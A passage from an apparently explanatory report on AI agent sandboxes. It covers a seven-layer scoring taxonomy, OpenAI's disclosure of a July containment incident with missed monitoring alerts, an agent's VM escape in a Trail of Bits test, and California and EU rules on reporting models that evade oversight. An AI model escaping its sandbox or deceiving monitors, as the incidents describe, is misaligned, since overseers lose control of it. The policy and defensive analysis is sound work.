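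OpenAI wrote the report about itself, so it had an interest in how the story came across. The report does include several warnings the company missed, which counts in its favour. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles incidents in training and testing.

### A scoring scheme for agent sandboxes

Disclosures are hard to compare when every company describes its sandbox in its own words. The developer who blogs as georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a common format. The scheme, published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

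- 0: nothing enforces a limit.
- 1: the program can ignore or get around the limit.
- 2: separate software enforces the limit, and an operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the hardware enforces the limit, or the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the user can adjust the control. The first release covered 26 products. The table gives the strength scores for E2B, which runs code in Firecracker microVMs, for Claude Code on a user's own machine, and for Claude Code combined with a tool called nono. A dash means the product doesn't address the layer.

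| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | Claude Code with nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk use | 4 | – | – |
| File access | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network access | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Control over particular actions | – | 2 | 3 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The format's most useful feature is that it doesn't total the scores. Readers can see that E2B separates the agent strongly from the host but scores 1 for credentials, which means the agent can read any secret passed to it. georgebuilds says the most common set-up combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials. He cites no survey to support "most common", but the set-up is dangerous because `analyse.py` could send out a key without escaping the virtual machine.

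The scheme's verdicts on threats follow fixed rules. According to the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a product fully addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 for each of files, network and credentials. Neither E2B nor Claude Code qualifies on its own, because each scores 1 for credentials.

Under the scoring guide, a layer can score at most 1 if there is a way to bypass the sandbox. Claude Code scores 3 for separation even though it can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. This may be because reviewers are supposed to score a product's strongest mode, and users can turn off the option to run commands outside. The sandbox is off by default, so the 3 doesn't describe the protection users have if they keep the default settings.

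Strength also describes the kind of barrier, not how likely it is to hold. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent escaped from a virtual machine that would presumably have scored 4, because it relied on the processor's virtualisation features. For a combination of two products, the scheme takes the higher score in each layer, which assumes that the products work properly together.

The guide ranks evidence from hands-on testing highest, followed by source code, official documentation, and blog posts. It warns that scores based only on code and documents are preliminary and don't amount to a security audit. The project supplies a program that runs harmless checks from inside a sandbox, such as trying to connect to a public site. A check like that could have caught the fault in Anthropic's runtime, but it wouldn't find a zero-day and can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox.

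TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, tries to score OpenAI's test environment from public disclosures. It mostly fails because OpenAI's announcement called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and gave no information about file access or resource limits. The columnist gives the network boundary a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. OpenAI's technical report fills some of the gaps by describing containers inside a virtual machine.

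He also finds that the scheme has no layer for responding after containment fails, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials, and that it scores whether logs exist but not how soon a person acts on them. Both omissions matter for the July incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, but the tests went on, and a good score for logging would have concealed that.

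### What California requires

These disclosures were voluntary, but the largest AI developers now also have legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) applies its main requirements to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Among other things, the framework has to cover:

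- how the company protects unreleased models from theft
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages risks from its own use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

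None of this requires a company to describe its sandbox in detail. The duty on internal use is the most relevant, because a company would explain there how it contains its own agents. But the law requires the company to describe its approach, so a general statement about isolated environments might be enough. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, which gives a published description more weight than an ordinary marketing claim.

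The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

The two tests for a hidden detail would help a company write that justification. It could say it withheld the alarm thresholds of its monitors because attackers who knew them would stay below them. It would find it harder to defend hiding that thousands of agents share one login, since revealing that is dangerous only if the design is weak. The exception for trade secrets is harder to police, because a company can have a good commercial reason to hide something that would also help outsiders judge its safety.

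### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code and signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are listed as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

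The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) separates what the public sees from what the regulator sees. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety framework and of each model report, with high-level descriptions of the risks and safeguards, but only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. Signatories may remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike the California law, the code's publication rule doesn't require them to explain what they removed.

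The EU's AI Office gets much more. Signatories must give the Office the full report on each model by its release, although the Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days. They can redact only what national security law requires. On request, they must also supply detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards.

The AI Office therefore acts somewhat like a confidential auditor that the company didn't choose and doesn't pay, which removes one weakness of private audits. But the public has to trust the office to understand what it reads, and its files become a valuable target for anyone who wants to learn how several leading companies protect their models.

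Both systems keep incident reports largely out of public view. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. Under the EU code, a company sends the AI Office a report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about the model's role, and later adds an analysis of the cause.

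California law doesn't automatically count a sandbox escape as an incident. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's July incident fits that description. The incident fits the EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach more easily, although the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype. In either case, the public would have had no right to read the resulting report, so outsiders know about the shared login and the missed alerts mainly because OpenAI chose to publish.
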